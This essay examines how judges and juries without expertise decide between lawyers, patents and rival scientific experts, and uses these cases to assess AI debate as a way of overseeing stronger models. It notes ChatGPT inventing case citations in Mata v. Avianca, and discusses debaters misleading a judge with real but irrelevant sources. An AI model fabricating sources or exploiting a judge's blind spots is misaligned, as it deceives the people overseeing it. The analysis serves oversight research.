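*Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (Levy, 2018) uses court records from 1998 to 2017 to compare results with and without lawyers ("pro se" means representing oneself). It leaves out the kinds of case brought mostly by prisoners and counts only cases that ended in a final judgment for one side. The table gives the percentage of these cases that plaintiffs won.

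| Type of case | Both sides had lawyers | Only the plaintiff had none | Only the defendant had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights | 18 | 2 | 43 |
| Employment discrimination | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Products liability | 13 | 5 | 82 |
| Contract | 69 | 8 | 92 |
| Property | 77 | 2 | 87 |
| All cases | 51 | 4 | 86 |

These gaps are very large, but they do not measure how much difference a lawyer makes. Many American lawyers take a share of the winnings instead of a fee, so they prefer plaintiffs who are likely to win, and people with weak claims end up representing themselves. The comparison also leaves out cases that settle, and a lawyer may help most by getting a good settlement.

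Randomised trials avoid this selection problem, because chance decides who gets a lawyer. Levy describes one by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, who studied people facing eviction in a district court. Everyone in the trial got limited legal help, and a randomly chosen group also got a lawyer to represent them. About one-third of those with only limited help kept their homes, compared with about two-thirds of those with a lawyer.

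Other trials have been less encouraging. "Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance" (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) reported on a trial in which a student-run clinic at Harvard offered free representation to people seeking unemployment benefits. The offer had no detectable effect on whether they won, and it slowed their cases down. An eviction trial in a specialised housing court also found no clear benefit from full representation over limited help. This may be because officials who hear the same kind of claim every day, mostly from people without lawyers, know what to ask. If so, a lawyer matters most in front of a judge who expects the parties to develop the case.

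Courts have also tried giving litigants some of the missing knowledge. In a 2011 survey, 87 of 90 federal districts had at least one scheme to help people without lawyers, such as standard forms or access to a clerk who could answer questions. One court in Illinois offers a thirty-five-page handbook. Chief judges and clerks generally thought these measures helped, but Levy found that win rates were not meaningfully better in courts that had adopted particular schemes than in courts that had not. He also found no meaningful improvement in the Eastern District of New York when he compared results before and after a thorough reform with results in neighbouring districts.

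The courts did not adopt these schemes at random, and Levy points out that the schemes may have made hearings more humane or settlements fairer. Still, Fish would probably have expected a handbook to do little for a beginner.

### What the judge cannot look up

A judge who knows the law can make up for a litigant's ignorance of it, but not for facts the litigant leaves out. Suppose a landlord is evicting a tenant who called a housing inspector about the heating. In many American states, a landlord may not evict someone in retaliation for such a complaint. The judge may know this rule or can look it up. But a tenant who has never heard of it has no reason to mention the call, and the judge cannot learn about the call from legal research.

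So a tenant's ignorance of the law leaves the judge without some of the facts. This may partly explain why people without lawyers do so badly even before judges who are willing to read their papers generously. According to Levy, federal judges also list other problems, including ignorance of precedent, late filings and litigants' failure to understand the legal consequences of their own actions. A judge can supply the precedent, but it is often too late to do much about the rest.

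The judge could ask the tenant whether there had been any complaints about the flat. Ginsburg quotes a 1960 comparison in which the German system relies on "a judge of paternalistic bent" and less combative lawyers, while the American one puts energetic lawyers in front of a detached judge. But every question that helps the tenant hurts the landlord, and critics worry that more active judges would stop being neutral.

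Unlike the tenant, an AI debater would be able to identify the facts that matter and volunteer them. But a judge with a concept gap may not see why a fact matters or know what to ask about it. Letting the judge ask questions, as Irving and Askell's organisers did, helps with misunderstandings that the judge can put into words.

### Complaints written with AI

Since 2023, anyone with an internet connection has been able to produce a document that sounds as if a lawyer wrote it. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy 2026; Joshua Levy, not the Levy of the earlier study) looked for the effect on federal courts. For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for roughly 11% of civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, but in the 2025 fiscal year they accounted for 16.8%. Their cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to more than 41,000, and nearly all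 of the increase came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The increase was concentrated in areas like civil rights and foreclosure, where a lawsuit begins with a fairly standard story, and was barely visible in areas like patents.

Shah and Levy also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 filed before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints by lawyers and probably too few by people without lawyers.

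The results hardly changed. Among cases that ended within 180 days, people without lawyers won outright less than 1% of the time, both before and after the new tools arrived. This is lower than the 4% in the earlier study partly because the total here includes settlements and dismissals. But the number of filings, orders and other entries in these cases during their first 180 days rose by 158% per court, so judges had more to read.

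Everyone got access to the tools at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Shah and Levy do not claim to show cause and effect. AI might have improved some people's cases while encouraging others to file hopeless ones, leaving the average unchanged. But we would expect these figures if better wording solved only a small part of the litigants' problem.

### Invented cases

Language models also make up precedents. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury from a serving cart filed a brief citing several decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the decisions. The judge, Kevin Castel, could not find them either, and asked the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of them, who confirmed that it did not exist. He fined the passenger's lawyers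 and their firm $5,000.

Invented cases are easy to expose because everyone can consult the same published reports. The airline's lawyers had a strong incentive to check the citations, but Judge Castel could have checked them himself. The great advantage of a judge who shares the advocates' training and sources is that he can check their claims independently.

Judges do not always check the rulings they issue. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, apparently drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two decisions that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and the appeal judges threw out the order. Later that year, two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI on rulings that contained serious errors, which lawyers had noticed. An opponent is a valuable second check even for a judge who knows the law, but that check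 may be missing when the opponent has no lawyer.

Some of this protection could carry over to AI debate. A judge with no scientific training can check whether a paper exists, and a designer could require debaters to cite only sources the judge can open. A debater who cites a real source for something it does not support is harder to catch. Castel could have read a genuine precedent and seen that it was about something else. In Irving and colleagues' example of the enormous proof, the judge can find and read Theorem 14.2 and still not know whether Lemma 23.8 follows.

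## Judges interpreting patents

In a patent case, both sides usually have expert lawyers, and the judge shares their legal training as fully as the judges did in *Millis*. But the judge often lacks technical knowledge. This matters even for questions of law, because judges must read the key words of a patent as a chemist or an engineer would.

### How a few words decide a case

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, in exchange for a full public description. The description goes in the patent's specification, and the claims define what the inventor owns. The Supreme Court's *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996) gives the example of a claim to a ceiling fan whose three blades are fixed to a solid rod that a motor turns. The claim would also cover a rival's version of the same fan with a cord added for switching it on, and might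 cover one with a hollow rod instead of a solid one.

Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's. He sued Westview, whose system also printed bar-coded tickets but tracked invoices and money, not clothes. Markman's claim described a product that could "maintain an inventory total", so the case depended heavily on the meaning of "inventory". If a record of money owed was enough, Westview might be infringing, but if an inventory had to include the clothes, Westview was not infringing. A jury heard Markman's witness explain the claim and found infringement. The trial judge decided that "inventory" included the clothes and overruled the jury. On appeal to the Federal Circuit, which hears all American patent appeals, Judge Mayer wrote that "to decide what the claims mean is nearly always to decide the case".

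"Inventory" is an everyday word, but many claims use technical ones. Courts give words in a claim the meaning they would have to a person of ordinary skill in the field, unless the inventor gave them a special meaning. This makes sense because competitors in that field need to know what they may and may not do. *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (Moore, 2001) describes a case in which the judge decided that the relevant reader had a technical degree or equivalent experience, and then had to work out what such a person would understand by "restricting" something "to a predetermined range of heights".

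Judges start with the patent and its prosecution history, the written exchanges between the applicant and the patent office. They can also consult dictionaries, textbooks and expert witnesses. Some judges decide from the lawyers' briefs alone, while others hold a small trial, called a Markman hearing.

### Why judges and not juries

Markman argued that he had a constitutional right to have a jury decide what "inventory" meant. The justices found no clear answer in eighteenth-century practice and unanimously gave the job to judges, partly because judges interpret documents all the time. They also considered that later courts are more likely to read a patent the same way if the meaning of its claims is a question of law.

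Neither reason concerns technology, which a judge may understand no better than a juror. Markman pointed out that the meaning of a technical term can depend on which expert to believe, and that juries are supposed to be good at judging witnesses. The Supreme Court replied that judges would rarely have to choose on credibility alone, because they could test each expert's definition against the rest of the patent. It quoted a nineteenth-century treatise saying that judges may use experts but need not "blindly follow such testimony".

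This test is promising for any judge with a concept gap, because someone who does not know what a word means can still notice that a proposed meaning makes nonsense of another paragraph. The test fails when two meanings both fit, though the Court doubted that trial judges would run into many such cases.

### Three kinds of molecular weight

Teva, a drug company, sold Copaxone, a treatment for multiple sclerosis. The active ingredient, copolymer-1, is a mixture of molecules of different sizes, and Teva's patent claimed a way of making it with "a molecular weight of about 5 to 9 kilodaltons". Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version, argued that the claim was too vague to be valid, because chemists can calculate the molecular weight of a mixture in three ways:

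- The peak average is the weight of the most common molecule.
- The number average is the ordinary mean, the total weight divided by the number of molecules.
- The weight average is a mean in which heavier molecules count for more.

Suppose a sample has ten molecules, of which four weigh 6 kilodaltons, three weigh 8 and three weigh 20. Its peak average is 6, inside Teva's range, but its number average is 10.8, outside it. Whether a competitor infringes could depend on which average the patent means.

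The Supreme Court's *Teva Pharmaceuticals v. Sandoz* (2015) shows how hard it is to borrow another profession's concepts. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, described three kinds of average molecular weight and introduced the scientific name of each with the words "we are told". He illustrated them with ten molecules, of which four weigh 6 kilodaltons, three weigh 8 and three weigh 9. He correctly calculated a peak average of 6 and a number average of 7.5, but he put the weight average above 8 and said the exact figure depended on how much extra weight the heavier molecules were given. The standard formula fixes that extra weight by counting each molecule in proportion to its own weight, which gives 7.72. A chemistry student could have corrected the mistake, though it made no difference to the ruling.

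The trial judge, Barbara Jones, had decided that the patent meant the peak average. The patent described a laboratory technique that produces a chart called a chromatogram, and Teva's expert, Gregory Grant, testified that chemists can read the peak average straight off it. The other two averages need further calculations that the patent did not describe. Sandoz objected that one of the patent's figures contradicted this reading, because the legend gave a sample's molecular weight as 7.7 kilodaltons but the curve peaked at about 6.8. Grant said converting chromatogram data into a curve would shift the peak slightly, Sandoz's expert said it would not, and Jones believed Grant.

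The argument over the patent's validity had narrowed to whether a peak moves when someone redraws a graph. Jones could not test that herself, so she could only decide which chemist to believe.

The Federal Circuit reversed her decision without accepting Grant's explanation. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was the wrong way to review her decision. The meaning of a claim is a question of law, which appeal judges decide afresh. But when a trial judge has settled a disputed fact about the science, or about how people in a field use a term, the appeal judges must accept the finding unless it is clearly wrong. Breyer thought a trial judge who sat through the whole case had a better chance of becoming familiar with the science than appeal judges who read a transcript. The dissenters, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought interpreting a claim did not involve findings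 of fact in the relevant sense.

Teva then lost anyway in the Federal Circuit's *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), where Judge Kimberly Moore accepted Jones's findings about the chemistry but held the claim invalid. Teva's side had later applied for two related patents with nearly identical specifications, and both times the patent office objected that "average molecular weight" was unclear. In one application, Teva's side replied that the unit, kilodaltons, implied the weight average. This was a scientific mistake, since chemists use kilodaltons for all three averages. In the other, it replied that the term meant the peak average. Moore concluded that a skilled reader could not be reasonably certain which average the patent meant.

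Judge Mayer dissented. Jones had found that a skilled reader would ignore the statement about kilodaltons because it was obviously wrong, and Mayer thought the appeal judges had to accept this as a fact about chemists. Moore answered that the significance of the statement was a question of law. She thought a skilled reader would see that the applicants had chosen the weight average to get their patent, whether or not their chemistry was right.

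Moore's skilled reader knows chemistry but reads letters to the patent office much as a lawyer would. This makes the judge's task easier, because much of what this imaginary person thinks becomes a matter of law, but it also makes it less clear that a real chemist would give the same answer. *JUST OUT* (2015), a post on a patent law blog, reports that English courts upheld the equivalent patent, although its claims did not name a method of measurement either.

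### How often trial judges get it wrong

Moore had studied these problems as a law professor before she became a judge. She collected every appeal about the meaning of a patent claim that the Federal Circuit decided between the *Markman* ruling in April 1996 and the end of 2000, which came to 323 cases and 496 disputed readings. The Federal Circuit held that trial judges had got 28% of the readings wrong, including readings of ordinary words like "between" and "when". It found at least one wrong reading in 33% of the cases, and in 27% the mistake was enough to overturn the judgment.

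Trial judge William Young counted nine of his patent cases that had gone to the Federal Circuit. The court had reversed him in seven and fully upheld him in one. Another trial judge, Samuel Kent, complained that "people wearing propeller hats" would have the last word.

Misreading a patent can be expensive. In *Exxon v. Lubrizol* (1995), the trial judge adopted Exxon's reading of its patent, and a jury awarded the company $48 million, which the judge doubled. The Federal Circuit rejected both sides' readings, substituted its own and reversed the judgment. Judge Helen Nies dissented, saying Exxon had been expected to argue against "the unknowable position of the appellate court". The Supreme Court later raised a similar objection in *Sineneng-Smith*.

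A follow-up study by Moore covered 651 cases. Eyre, Cecil and Topor (2008), in *Patent Claim Construction*, quote its findings that judges misinterpreted 34.5% of terms and got at least one term wrong in 37.5% of cases. Schwartz, in *Pre-Markman Reversal Rates*, says the reversal rate hovered between 20 and 45 percent.

The rate at which appeal judges reversed trial judges' readings of patents later fell. Anderson and Menell, in *Informal Deference*, attribute the fall to the appeal judges, who still claimed to decide each reading afresh but had in practice begun to defer to the trial judge. They found even the lower rate alarming. If they are right about the cause, the fall is weak evidence that trial judges had become better at reading patents.

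### What a reversal rate measures

The rate depends partly on which cases a researcher counts. The Federal Circuit can uphold a judgment without writing an opinion. Moore obtained the briefs in all 161 such cases and found 78 that concerned the meaning of a claim. If she had counted only cases with opinions, the share with a mistake would have been about 44% instead of 33%. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) examines how choices like this produce different reversal rates for the same court.

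Appeals are also an unusual sample of patent cases. Moore's 323 appeals come from years in which parties filed almost 11,000 patent lawsuits. Most patent suits settle early, and not every losing party appeals. If losing parties tend to appeal when they think the judge made a mistake, judges do better than the rate suggests. Some economists argue instead that clear cases settle and only close ones go on, which would push the rate towards 50% however good the judges are. Moore doubted this theory because appeal courts consistently uphold most decisions.

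The hardest problem is that the Federal Circuit itself may be wrong. Moore's best example is a patent on eyeglass frames with "greater than 3% elasticity". Suppose a piece of the frame is stretched by 5% and springs back by 4%, staying slightly deformed. It qualifies if the phrase means that the frame must spring back by more than 3%, but not if it means that the frame must recover completely from a stretch of more than 3%. In 1996 a panel of three Federal Circuit judges unanimously upheld the first reading. In 1997 another panel of three, including one judge from the earlier panel, unanimously adopted the second reading and held that a second trial judge had been wrong to use the first.

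The Federal Circuit explained that the earlier ruling came at a preliminary stage, before the parties had presented the full evidence. Moore did not accept this, because both panels had relied on the same patent and the same prosecution history. Federal Circuit judges dissented on only 3% of the terms in her study, but this doesn't show that different panels would agree, because the two conflicting eyeglass rulings were both unanimous.

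Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence of correctness for patents than for the statutes in Kahan and colleagues' experiment. A patent claim is supposed to mean what people in the field would take it to mean, so judges could all agree and still be wrong about how those people would read it.

### Teaching the judge

One remedy is a tutorial, in which the parties explain the technology to the judge before arguing about the claim. The judge can ask basic questions, but each side has an incentive to teach the subject in a way that favors its own reading. A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, or a technical adviser who explains the science in private. Private advice is harder for the parties to correct, because their lawyers may never hear about the adviser's mistakes. Vanderbilt objected to judges doing their own legal research for the same reason.

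Eyre and colleagues surveyed American trial judges who had recently interpreted patents. The judges said they rarely appointed their own experts or special masters (outside specialists who handle part of a case for the judge), and professional guidelines recommended using both cautiously. The survey covered what judges did, so it cannot show whether judges who got more help read the patents more accurately.

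Some courts instead try to limit the dispute. The patent rules of the Northern District of California require the parties to make disclosures that define and narrow their disagreements about the claims before the judge considers infringement. This saves the judge from learning the whole field, but what remains is likely to be the hardest part. The question about the graph in *Teva* was narrow, but answering it still required a chemist's expertise.

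### Appointing a judge who knows

Supporters of specialist judges hope that practice will make judges better at interpreting patents. In 2011 the United States began a ten-year pilot programme in which judges in selected districts could volunteer to take more patent cases. Other judges who were randomly assigned a patent case could pass it to a volunteer. It is hard to learn much by comparing the two groups, because the volunteers were probably more interested in patents to begin with and the other judges could keep the cases they liked.

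*Practice Makes Perfect?* (Schwartz, 2008) examined Federal Circuit appeals from 1996 to 2007 and found no sign that trial judges interpreted patents better after the court had reviewed their earlier readings. Schwartz (2009) compared trial judges with the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that hears patent disputes over imports. The commission's judges hear patent cases much more often than trial judges do, but the Federal Circuit found mistakes in the commission's readings about as often as in theirs.

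Scientific training did not make a visible difference either. When Moore wrote, four of the Federal Circuit's twelve active judges had technical backgrounds, and they were no more or less likely than the others to disagree with a trial judge's reading. This is a weak test, because panels of three almost always voted together, which would hide any difference between the members. Most of the court's law clerks had also studied science or engineering, so judges without technical backgrounds may have had expert help.

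All of these studies measure success by the Federal Circuit's rulings. If those rulings are as unpredictable as the eyeglass cases suggest, a judge's improvement in understanding engineers would not show up in the figures. So the studies are reasonable evidence that experience does not help judges predict the Federal Circuit, but much weaker evidence about whether it helps them understand patents.

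Oldfather, in *Judging, Expertise, and the Rule of Law* (2012), reviews the broader case for specialist courts. He accepts that specialists work faster, which matters when courts have too many cases, but thinks the claim that they make better decisions is overstated. He draws on the psychology of expertise and notes the complaint that specialists in many fields are overconfident and lose sight of the bigger picture. The best argument for specialist courts is consistency. Congress gave one court all the patent appeals so that a patent would mean the same thing across the country, and that consistency could be worth having even if specialists were no more accurate than other judges.

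Specialising in patent law is also different from knowing the technology. A chemistry degree would have helped a judge in *Teva*, but not necessarily in a software case. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers much of the European Union, addresses this by keeping a pool of technically qualified judges from different fields. A panel in its central division has two legally trained judges and one technical judge with experience in the relevant field. Appeals usually go to three legal and two technical judges. Technical judges must also know something about patent litigation, so they share some background with both the lawyers and the engineers.

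A chemist on the panel would probably have corrected Breyer's arithmetic in the first draft. The risk is that the other judges would depend on a colleague they cannot check. The parties can challenge an expert witness in open court, but they may never find out what a technical judge told the others in private. That judge's knowledge may also be out of date.

A court can close the gap in this way because there are chemists to appoint. The designers of an AI debate could do the same when some people understand the subject, for example by putting a chemist on the panel for a debate about chemistry. If the debaters rely on ideas that no human has, the only available adviser would be another AI system, and the judge would have to decide whether to trust it.

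## Rival scientific experts in court

Disputes between opposing scientific experts are the closest thing in court to AI debate. Each side picks and pays its own expert, both experts know the field, and the person deciding may not have studied science since school. In *Teva*, Judge Jones had to decide which of two chemists to believe about a graph. American judges and jurors often have to choose between scientists on much larger questions, such as whether a drug causes birth defects.

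In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later a prominent American judge, asked how jurors could judge between two statements founded on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, still treat his question as the basic paradox of expert evidence. Courts hear experts on questions jurors cannot answer themselves, but when two experts disagree, the jurors have to decide who is right.

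Hand wanted courts to appoint a neutral expert, or a board of them, to advise the jury on the general science. Ten years later, by then a judge, he complained that nobody knew how long courts would "blunder along" without such help (quoted in Dillon 2018, *Expertise on Trial*).

### The Bendectin case

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller were born with serious birth defects. Their mothers had taken Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy, and the families sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The company relied on an epidemiologist who had reviewed more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the studies had found that Bendectin caused birth defects in humans.

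Gross recounts in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence* that the families replied with sworn statements from eight experts. These experts pointed to test-tube and animal studies that did find a link, and to chemical similarities between Bendectin and substances known to cause birth defects. They had also recalculated the data from some of the published human studies and said the new results showed a risk, but no journal had published the recalculations.

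A layperson can follow all of this, but will find it hard to judge how much a result in animals tells us about people, or whether someone who recalculates another researcher's data has corrected an error or introduced one.

In 1989 the trial judge excluded the families' evidence on causation, which ended the case before a jury heard it (Haack 2007). The judge relied on a test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a murder defendant had wanted to use the results of an early lie detector. Under *Frye*, a scientific technique was admissible only if it had "gained general acceptance" in its field.

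In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced the general acceptance test and required judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's methods were reliable. It suggested that they consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether other scientists reviewed it before publication, how often the technique gives wrong answers, and whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

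According to *Federal Philosophy of Science*, the justices all agreed that *Frye* no longer applied, but only a majority joined the passage about testing. That passage drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist complained that the ruling would turn judges into "amateur scientists". He admitted that he did not know what falsifiability meant and suspected that some other judges would not either.

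A judge screening experts has to decide only whether they used sound methods to reach their opinions, not whether the drug Bendectin is harmful. This should be easier than settling the scientific question, but only if someone outside a field can recognise a good method in it.

The appeal judges who got the case back in 1995 were not confident that they could judge the science. They described themselves as "no match for any of the witnesses", and excluded the families' evidence again. They put a lot of weight on whether the families' experts had done their research independently of the lawsuit, which they could decide without judging the science. None of those experts had studied Bendectin's effect on this kind of birth defect before a lawyer hired them. It is sensible for a lawyer to ask about this, but the answer is evidence about the experts' motives and gives little indication of whether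 their calculations were right.

### Testing the judges

Rehnquist's suspicion was justified. In a survey published in 2001, Gatowski and colleagues asked 400 state judges about the *Daubert* questions. Dillon reports the results for two of them:

| | Called it useful | Clearly understood it | Clearly misunderstood it | Asked what it meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 88% | 6% | 35% | 16% |
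| Error rate | 91% | 4% | 10% | 1 judge |

One judge said falsifiability meant checking whether someone had falsified the evidence. The interviewers would have defined the term on request, but most judges did not ask. Their failure to ask is more worrying than their ignorance, because judges who don't know they have misunderstood something won't look for help.

Many working scientists can spot a bad study without being able to define falsifiability, and in 2000 Kovera and McAuliff tested whether judges can too. They gave 144 Florida trial judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist wanted to testify about a study. Some judges read about a sound study and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to whether the judges would admit the testimony. Wingate and Thornton found much the same with federal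 judges and age discrimination cases. The quality of the published support for an expert's conclusions hardly mattered to these judges, who preferred general acceptance, the old *Frye* test, to the newer criteria.

The effect on actual rulings also seems to have been modest. Dixon and Gill examined 399 rulings on expert evidence in civil cases between 1980 and 1999 and found that judges excluded more of it for about four years after *Daubert* and then less again. Groscup and colleagues studied 693 criminal appeals and found no significant change in how often courts admitted experts. The four *Daubert* criteria seemed to influence those courts less than older questions such as whether the evidence was relevant. Beecher-Monas argues that many judges ignore the science, excluding evidence no scientist would dispute and admitting evidence with no scientific basis.

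A judge who lacks the scientific knowledge to assess experts' methods must still rule on whether those methods are reliable. In *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), a case about a weight-loss supplement, the trial judge said that he lacked this knowledge and let the experts testify. The appeal court held that he had abused his discretion.

However, nobody told the judges in the Florida experiment that the study had no control group. In a real case, the other side's lawyers and experts would have pointed this out at length. A supporter of AI debate could fairly object that the experiment included no opposing debater. The more important question is whether laypeople judge better once an opponent has shown them the flaw.

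### Why the choice may be arbitrary

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer argued in the late 1990s that the opponent will not help much. His argument, as Dillon sets it out, is roughly as follows.

1. A court needs a reason for its findings. If a judge tossed a coin to decide whether a traffic light had been red, we would reject the verdict even if the coin happened to be right.
2. A non-expert cannot choose between two experts on the strength of their scientific arguments, because a non-expert does not understand them.
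3. So the non-expert has to go by something else, such as whether each expert is logically consistent, how they come across, or what qualifications they have.
4. None of these is good enough. Laypeople notice only the most obvious lapses in logic. A convincing manner has no particular connection with the truth. Qualifications help only if the court knows which ones matter, which is itself a question for experts, and rival experts often have equally good ones.
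5. So when two sincere experts have similar qualifications, a non-expert will on average do no better than someone tossing a coin.

Brewer's remedy is a judge who wears "two hats", with both legal authority and scientific training. Dillon replies that nobody can be trained in every science that comes before a court, and proposes a permanent office of scientists inside the federal courts. These scientists would decide the technical questions before trial and testify at trial. The Unified Patent Court's technical judges are a version of the same idea.

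Step 2 is the weakest, because understanding is a matter of degree and part of an expert witness's job is to teach. Had the Bendectin case gone to a jury, the jurors could have understood that more than thirty studies of people had found no link to birth defects, and could have asked why the families' experts preferred studies of rats. Step 4 is also too quick, because several signs that are each slightly better than chance can be useful together. But Brewer's conclusion applies only to closely matched experts, and in those cases the signs are weakest and there are only the arguments to judge by.

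Michael and colleagues suggest an AI debate between two copies of one model, which fits this description. The debaters have the same training, past performance and incentives, so a judge who cannot follow their arguments has almost no other basis for choosing between them.

### Signs a layperson can use

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001) he listed five things a novice can consider when two experts disagree: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of each expert, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

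A Texas trial shows how they work when both sides want to win. In 1988 Curtis Weeks, a prisoner with HIV, spat in a guard's face during an escape attempt and said that he was going to take somebody with him. Texas charged him with attempted murder, which required an act that could have caused death. Saliva does not transmit HIV, but the jury convicted him, and three courts upheld the conviction. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, describes the four people who testified as experts on HIV:

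- Mark Dowell, an infectious diseases doctor called by the prosecution, said that the chance of transmission was low "but certainly not zero".
- Paul Cameron, also for the prosecution, was a psychologist with no medical training whom the American Psychological Association had expelled. He said most experts agreed that there had been about ten cases of transmission through saliva.
- Lorraine Day, the prosecution's third expert, was an orthopaedic surgeon who had read about AIDS on her own. She said that there were documented cases.
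- Richard Pollard, for the defence, was a professor who ran a research programme on HIV. He said that nobody had ever shown transmission through saliva.

Goldman accepts that a novice cannot assess the experts' technical arguments directly, but thinks the novice may notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other cannot. Pollard did well by this measure, offering other explanations for the supposed cases and testifying that HIV in saliva is inactive. But an expert who has prepared with a lawyer will have an answer to everything, right or wrong, and quick answers may only show who has testified more often.

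Three of the four experts wrongly thought that Weeks could have infected the guard. The prosecution had chosen those three, so their majority was little evidence that they were right. Goldman similarly warns that if a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he tells them, their agreement adds no support to his opinion. Agreement among a thousand copies of an AI model likewise adds no support to the opinion of one copy.

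Past performance would be the best sign of an expert's reliability if it were available. Someone who correctly predicts eclipses can impress people who don't understand astronomy. But experts on causation rarely make predictions that a jury could check, and a verdict does not show whether the winning expert was right. Designers could keep a better record of an AI debater on questions whose answers they know, but they would still have to assume that it behaves the same way on questions whose answers nobody knows.

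Knowing that an expert has an interest in the answer is less useful when both experts are working for somebody. Saks (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous. The experts probably did not intend to deceive anyone, so looking for dishonest witnesses would not have caught the problem.

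Satta argues that in Weeks's case anyone could have seen from the witnesses' backgrounds that Cameron and Day were speaking outside their fields, and that the judge should not have let them testify. This seems right, but excluding them might not have saved Weeks. The jurors would still have heard Dowell, who was properly qualified, say that the chance was above zero. They had to decide whether spitting "could have" killed the guard, and they may have thought that a tiny chance was enough. A scientist's cautious "not zero" is easy to confuse with a lawyer's "could", and nobody on the jury was well placed to notice the difference.

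### What a second expert does to jurors

Levett and Kovera (2008) tested whether an opposing expert teaches jurors to recognise bad science. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an expert testified about research that was sound in some versions and flawed in others. Some read no reply, while others read a reply from a second expert, who either criticised the first expert's methods or did not.

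A second expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, and the effect did not depend on the quality of the first expert's research. If opposing experts worked as they should, jurors would have trusted the sound research more than the flawed research once someone had explained the flaws. In a 2009 follow-up, the same researchers reported limited evidence that opposing experts made jurors more sensitive to research quality, strong evidence that they made jurors more sceptical, and little sign of a direct effect on verdicts.

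This is a problem for debate, which depends on judges telling good criticisms from bad ones. A judge who trusts both debaters less after every exchange has learned nothing about which of them is right, but still has to pick a winner. The flaws were also fairly basic. If jurors are unmoved when an expert points out a basic flaw in a study's design, it is hard to be optimistic that they would respond to more difficult ones.

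The jurors only read a transcript, though, and could not ask questions. In the debate game, a debater can choose which point to explain and keep explaining it until the judge understands. So the experiments are better evidence of how courts use experts than of the most an opponent could achieve.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied how jurors respond to testimony that is too difficult for them. Mock jurors watched a video of a trial about whether PCBs, chemicals once common in electrical equipment, had made a worker ill. The researchers varied the complexity of the expert's testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was highly complex, but made no difference when it was simple.

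Neil Vidmar and Shari Diamond, who have a higher opinion of juries, point out that judges tell jurors to consider an expert's credentials, so jurors who rely on them are not failing to do their job. Relying on credentials is also reasonable when jurors cannot follow the argument and the experts' credentials differ. But this reliance means that the harder the question, the less the verdict depends on what the experts said. Supervisors would want AI debate for the hardest questions, where this would matter most.

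### The case for juries

The evidence suggests that jurors handle expert testimony better than critics claim. Brekke and colleagues found that jurors paid closer attention to rival experts than to a single court-appointed expert. Vidmar and Diamond conclude from their review that jurors generally examine expert testimony critically.

Valerie Hans compared how well judges and mock jurors understood testimony about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and forensic scientists can recover from hairs. Both groups averaged between eight and nine correct answers on an eleven-question test. They differed significantly on only three questions, with the judges doing better on two and the jurors on one. In real trials, judges and juries usually agree on the outcome, and complex evidence does not make them disagree more often.

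Steiner-Dillon (2019) argues in *Epistemic Exceptionalism* that agreement between judges and jurors proves little if neither group understands the science. The paper reviews the research and concludes that judges have little advantage over jurors on complex evidence outside the law. In an experiment by Kahan and colleagues, by contrast, judges were much less biased than the public when they interpreted statutes. Legal training appears to help people with legal questions but not much with other kinds.

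Judges and jurors are also poor at statistics. Suppose that blood from a crime scene matches 1% of men, including the defendant. If any of 10,000 other men in town could have committed the crime, about 100 of them would match too, so without other evidence the defendant's chance of being guilty is only about 1 in 101. Lawyers call it the prosecutor's fallacy to conclude from the match that he is 99% likely to be guilty. The defence attorney's fallacy is to call the match worthless because so many other men match, although it makes the defendant about a hundred times more likely to be guilty than he was before. Many mock jurors commit these fallacies, and on the whole jurors give statistics too little weight.

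An opponent could help a lot here, because the fallacy takes a minute to explain and the judge needs only arithmetic to follow. This is a capability gap, quite different from the problem of asking jurors whether a recalculation of birth defect data was legitimate. Hans's comprehension test showed that laypeople can follow one expert, but it didn't measure whether they can choose well between two.

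### Asking what scientists think

In "The Consensus Rule" (2022), Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes that jurors should decide whether the relevant scientists believe that Bendectin causes birth defects, rather than decide for themselves whether it does. Under the *Frye* test, judges used scientists' opinions to decide what jurors could hear, whereas Cheng wants jurors to follow those opinions in their verdict.

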